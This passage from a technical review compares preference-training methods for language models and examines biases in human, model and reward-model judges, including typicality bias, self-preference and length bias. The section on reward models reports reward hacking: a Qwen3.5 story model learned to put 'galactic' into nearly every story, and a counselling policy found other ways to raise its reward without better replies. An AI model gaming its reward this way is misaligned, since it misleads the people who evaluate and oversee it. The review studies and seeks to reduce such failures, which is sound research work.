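Balanced DPO scored best on every safety test, and general benchmark scores changed little. But the jailbreak tests used only 25 and 50 requests, and Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the models refused harmless ones. When they tested the method's parts, adding the scaling factor to DPO without the two weights raised the score on one test from 84.0% to 86.6%. Without those weights, the factor as printed equals 1 and should have no effect. Unless the researchers kept the weights inside the factor, this difference suggests how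 much results vary between runs.

Suan, from Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, compares the current probabilities of the two responses instead of their changes since the start of training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+\tau\big)+\beta\sum_{i\in\{w,l\}}\log\cosh\frac{\Delta_i}{2}\Big]$$

Suan's first term has its largest effect when the preferred response is less likely than the rejected one, so it concentrates training on good responses that are still unfamiliar compared with the bad ones. With $\tau=1$, a pair has a weight of 0.98 if the preferred response's log-probability is 5 lower than the rejected one's, and 0.002 if it is 5 higher. DPO would initially give both pairs a weight of 0.5. Suan's second term pulls both responses back towards their original probabilities. With $\beta=0.1$, this pull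 can balance the first term once the preferred response is about seven times as likely as the rejected one, so training stops early.

The first term depends on length. A refusal of 20 tokens at 0.5 each is far more probable than a harmful answer of 200 tokens at 0.8 each, so Suan would hardly train on that pair. This could make the model less likely to refuse too much, but also less safe than DPO makes it. The results fit that pattern. The table averages eight models, which Cherednichenko and Klypa first trained with SFT from their base versions:

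| Training | Attack success, AdvBench | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 42.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.31 |
| DPO | 5.6% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.93 |
| SafeDPO | 1.7% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.15 |
| Suan | 11.2% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.37 |

DPO and SafeDPO both had lower attack success rates than Suan, although the abstract of *Suan* describes its safety as superior. Suan's advantage is that it removed most harmful answers while refusing few harmless requests and keeping its answers helpful. On NoveltyBench, SafeDPO's models gave 8.8 distinct answers out of 10, slightly more than the 8.5 from Suan's, but much of that variety was of little use, since the answers averaged 1.8 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.9 for Suan's.

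Part of Suan's lead may come from tuning. Cherednichenko and Klypa chose its settings using some of the tests on which they compared the methods, while DPO and SafeDPO used their published defaults. DPO's high refusal rates contrast with the roughly 2% that Janiak and colleagues found. One reason may be that XSTest and OR-Bench are harder tests, because they contain harmless requests that sound dangerous. Another may be that Janiak and colleagues mixed general instructions into their preference data.

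SafeDPO's results are the least consistent. Cherednichenko and Klypa found it safer than DPO on AdvBench, while Zhao and colleagues found it less safe than DPO on average. Each group was proposing a competing method. No common test compares Balanced DPO with Suan.

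## Whether judges recognise good unfamiliar responses

In the safety experiments, replacing GPT-4o's judgements with a keyword check reversed some of the rankings. Results on novelty may depend just as much on the judge, because nearly every method relies on a person, a reward model or a language model to tell good unfamiliar responses from bad ones. A text's familiarity affects the judgements of all three, though not always in the same direction.

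### Human ratings and typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, the paper behind the prompting method of that name, tested whether people prefer typical text when they rate responses. They call such a preference typicality bias and model it as part of the reward:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real usefulness, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a base model without instruction training, and $\epsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is positive, the more probable of two equally useful responses gets the higher rating.

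To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers used HelpSteer, which has separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then checked whether average log-probability per token predicted which response people found more helpful. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. At 0.57, a response whose tokens are on average 1.85 times as probable as its rival's, a difference of one standard deviation in these data, wins about 59% of comparisons.

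In four other preference datasets, judges preferred the more probable response in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and base model. This tendency was weakest in human comparisons of summaries. GPT-4 labelled one of the four datasets, so not all of these figures reflect human judgement.

Part of the measured effect may reflect differences in clarity rather than bias, because a clear answer is often more predictable than an equally correct but muddled one.

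Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

With $\alpha=0.57$ and $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma$ is 6.7, which would turn odds of 100 to 1 between two equally useful responses into about 25 trillion to 1. But the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, while the estimate of $\alpha$ uses the average log-probability per token. For two 100-token responses, the exponent becomes $1+0.57/(100\times0.1)$, or 1.057, and the odds rise only to about 130 to 1. For two five-token responses, they rise to about 19,000 to 1. Typicality bias could therefore matter a lot for names and one-line jokes, but much less for long answers.

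### Language models as judges

Language-model judges seem to favour predictable answers more than people do. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity (how unpredictable the text is) under the judge model and compared its verdicts with the human votes. Four of the six older open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers clearly more than people did, as did the newer Llama models they added later. Whether the judge had written the answer itself made little difference for most judges.

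*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four families of open models. No judge assessed its own responses, but responses still got 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in their own family than from the other judges. Judges gave each token of text from their own family about twice the probability they gave tokens from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Accounting for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs did not reduce the effect, so it is unlikely that better answers explain it. The 61% reduction is a statistical association and may not be causal, because text from one family may share other features that its judge favours.

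Predictability explains only part of judges' preferences. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own outputs with others' among the quarter of texts that each judge found least surprising. Judges still favoured their own code (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no bias) but hardly favoured their own health answers (1.03). *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity.

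Self-preference persists in newer models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on medical questions and found that every judge favoured its own answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did.

The evidence from creative writing, where novelty matters most, is discouraging. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) reports human ratings of 100 stories by Reddit users and 100 by five recent models. People rated the two groups about equally creative, with averages of 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. A language-model judge gave every AI story a 5 for creativity and the human stories an average of 4.90. Among the human stories, the judge's creativity scores agreed only weakly with people's (a rank correlation of 0.23), and its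 surprise scores showed almost no agreement (0.01). Its scores for originality and novelty also fell as perplexity rose.

A judge that gives every AI story full marks cannot choose between two of them. Comparing two stories directly might work better than scoring them separately, but the study did not test this, and it used only one judge.

*Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) reports that language models give novelty more weight than usefulness when they judge creativity. This is compatible with the earlier finding, despite the apparent conflict, because a judge can give novelty great weight and still be poor at detecting it.

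### Reward models and unusual responses

Reward models' scores depend partly on style. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, scored 4,800 responses with five reward models and measured how typical each response was of each of ten language models. To separate a model's own style from text that is likely under any model, they compared each model's probability for a response with the median of the other nine. The correlations between this measure and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model's scores had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some language models' styles. An unfamiliar style can therefore raise or lower a response's score.

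Wording alone can also change which answer a reward model prefers. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong ones dropped by an average of 22.6%.

Training can exploit such errors. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model to write stories, using a reward model trained on human preferences. The reward kept rising, but the score on a separate writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. When another language model looked for such patterns during training and a judge penalised them, the reward was lower but the final benchmark score was 60.5.

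In a similar experiment on counselling, Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to the reward model's training data to target the habits they had found. The policy then learned mostly different ways to raise its reward without improving its replies.

A reward for variety might have discouraged the "galactic" stories, because the error made them alike. Other errors involve responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches for unusual responses that score high under one reward model and very low under another. Disagreement between reward models can therefore serve as a warning, although it does not reveal mistakes the models share.

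### Two opposite errors

A judge that undervalues unfamiliar text can make a harmless change look like a loss of quality. Suppose a DPO model and a novelty-trained model write equally useful answers, but the DPO model's tokens are on average 1.85 times as probable. With the typicality estimate of 0.57, the novelty-trained model would win only 41% of comparisons. This bias could explain some of the fall in DivPO's win rate at high thresholds.

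The same bias affects training. If an unusual answer is as good as a common one but scores lower, it may never enter the high-reward set that DivPO chooses from.

A judge that overrates strange text causes the opposite problem, and selecting for rarity makes it worse. Suppose 5% of a model's responses are strange and bad, and the reward model mistakenly accepts 4% of these. It also accepts 20% of the ordinary responses, all of them good. A random choice among the accepted responses would then be bad only about 1% of the time. But in a pool of 32 responses, the reward model accepts at least one bad response about 6% of the time. If that response is also the rarest one accepted, DivPO makes it the preferred one, so selecting for rarity increases the share of bad preferred responses about sixfold with the same judge.

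The same judge can make both errors, marking down an original joke and overrating a string of rare words that sounds impressive. A quality score alone therefore can't show whether a novelty method made responses better or worse.

### What win rates measure

Judge models determine the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Such judges used to strongly favour long answers, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the instruction, the model and the difference in answer length, then estimates the win rate at equal length. This raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98.

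Suppose a model leads the baseline by 0.8 in log-odds, and the regression attributes 0.5 of this to longer answers. Correcting for length lowers the model's win rate from 69% to 57%. The estimate is less reliable if nearly all of the model's answers are longer than the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression then has too few short answers to learn from, and AlpacaEval does not check for this.

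Length bias may be a smaller problem with newer judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found very little of it in 21 judge models. It also found that a judge's rank could change by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another, so a judge that does well on factual questions may be a poor judge of stories.

Neither benchmark corrects for predictability. Adding it to the regression, as Awuni and colleagues did, would show how much of a model's lead is associated with predictable text. But it could also remove real differences in quality, since clear writing tends to be predictable. Win rates also don't measure variety, because a model that gives the same excellent answer every time can score as well as one that gives ten different excellent answers.

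### Counting words and counting ideas

Unique words and embedding distance are cheap ways to measure variety, but both can rise while the ideas stay the same. Suppose a user wants a present for a friend who gardens, and each model gives three answers. The embedding distances are invented, and each answer is worth 8 out of 10 on its own:

| Answers | Unique words | Embedding distance | Distinct ideas | Utility |
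|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Give her gloves." "Give her some gloves." "Give her good gloves." | 5 | 0.05 | 1 | 3.3 |
| "Buy gardening gloves." "Sturdy gauntlets, perhaps?" "Handwear for muddy afternoons." | 10 | 0.35 | 1 | 3.3 |
| "Give her gloves." "Give her seeds." "Give her a spade." | 6 | 0.30 | 3 | 8.0 |

The gauntlets and handwear score best on both surface measures, yet a friend with one pair of gloves needs no second suggestion of gloves.

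The last two columns follow *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), which treats two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names therefore count as one. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100, so small differences in the number of distinct answers are not very informative.

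NoveltyBench also has a utility score, which combines variety and quality:

$$U=\frac{1-p}{1-p^k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p^{\,i-1}\,n_i\,u_i$$

Here $k$ is the number of answers, $u_i$ is the quality of the $i$-th answer, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer differs from all earlier ones and 0 otherwise. The patience $p$, set to 0.8, is the chance that a user asks for another answer after each one. In the example, the first answer contributes 3.3 and the next two can add 2.6 and 2.1.

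In the original tests, Llama-3.2-1B gave 6.74 distinct answers out of ten and GPT-4o gave 2.88, but GPT-4o had the higher utility, 3.27 compared with 2.81. Much of the small model's variety was of little use. A reward model supplies the quality scores, so its errors can still affect utility. The number of distinct answers does not depend on those scores, but it includes bad answers.

Tutone and colleagues found that word variety and embedding distance had almost no positive relationship with human ratings of creativity. Varied wording is therefore a poor substitute for readers' ratings of a story's creativity. The study measured variety within single stories, so it does not show whether the same measures also fail across several responses.

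### Quality of the preferred response

A novelty method can also appear to work because its preferred responses are better than those in the DPO baseline. Pan and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B model with DPO on UltraFeedback, using a reward model to sort the responses to each prompt into five levels of quality. The scores below are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs:

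| What changed | What stayed fixed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, from low to best | Worst response rejected | 25.8 → 36.5 |
| Rejected response, from high to worst | Best response preferred | 33.6 → 36.5 |

The preferred response had by far the larger effect. In a separate test, widening the reward gap from 1.92 to 3.54 points with the preferred responses unchanged raised the score by only 1.4 points. Improving the preferred responses while keeping the gap about the same raised it by 7 to 9 points.

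These results seem to conflict with *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which found the gap more important. But Pan and colleagues' gaps may already have been past the point where the gains level off, and their preferred responses varied much more in quality.

Pan and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for one common arrangement, in which the preferred responses are fixed and the current model writes the rejected ones. At the start of training, all pairs have equal weight, so the push against the rejected responses averages to

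$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The remaining push towards the preferred responses is SFT. For small $\beta$, DPO stays close to SFT with a weak KL penalty. In their experiments, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on UltraFeedback and plain SFT scored 35.8, compared with 19.0 and 18.7 on a smaller dataset. If a method always ranks another model's responses above the current model's own, much of its effect may therefore be imitation.

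Mixing in on-policy data did not make up for poor preferred responses. Replacing 10% of the pairs with partly on-policy ones helped less when the preferred responses were poorer, and raising the share to 20% brought no further gain with either the better or the poorer responses.

### A fair comparison with DPO

DPO and the novelty method should start from the same model and use the same prompts, candidate responses and number of judgements. If a novelty method chooses from 32 scored responses per prompt, the DPO baseline should use the best and worst of the same 32. The two methods' preferred responses should also have similar average quality. Otherwise, the comparison may only repeat Pan and colleagues' result.

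Matching responses on quality requires a judge without the biases described above. If the judge underrates unfamiliar text, an unusual response is better than a common one with the same score, so matching gives the novelty method an unearned advantage. If the judge overrates strange text, matching puts the novelty method at a disadvantage.

Both methods also need the same amount of tuning, including DPO's $\beta$ and the sampling temperature. Suppose DPO wins 52% of comparisons with 4.2 distinct answers at a temperature of 1, and 46% with 5.0 distinct answers at 1.3. A novelty method that wins 50% with 4.5 distinct answers is slightly worse and slightly more varied than DPO at a temperature of 1, but DPO would probably give about the same result at a temperature between 1 and 1.3, so the new method has gained nothing. It is more useful to plot each method's whole curve of quality and diversity,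 and compare diversity where quality is equal.

The final judge should have had no part in choosing the training pairs or providing the reward. It should not be told where the answers came from, and it should see them in both orders, because swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs in Awuni and colleagues' experiment. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) offers a practical setup for creative tasks, in which five judge models from several developers score answers blind and are instructed to ignore length.

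A panel of model judges can average out individual preferences, but not a shared liking for predictable text. People should therefore judge a sample as well, rating usefulness and originality separately so that typicality bias in one rating does not hide the other. The sample needs about 800 comparisons to give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. MACPO's human evaluation used 100 prompts per dataset, which was enough only because its leads were so wide.
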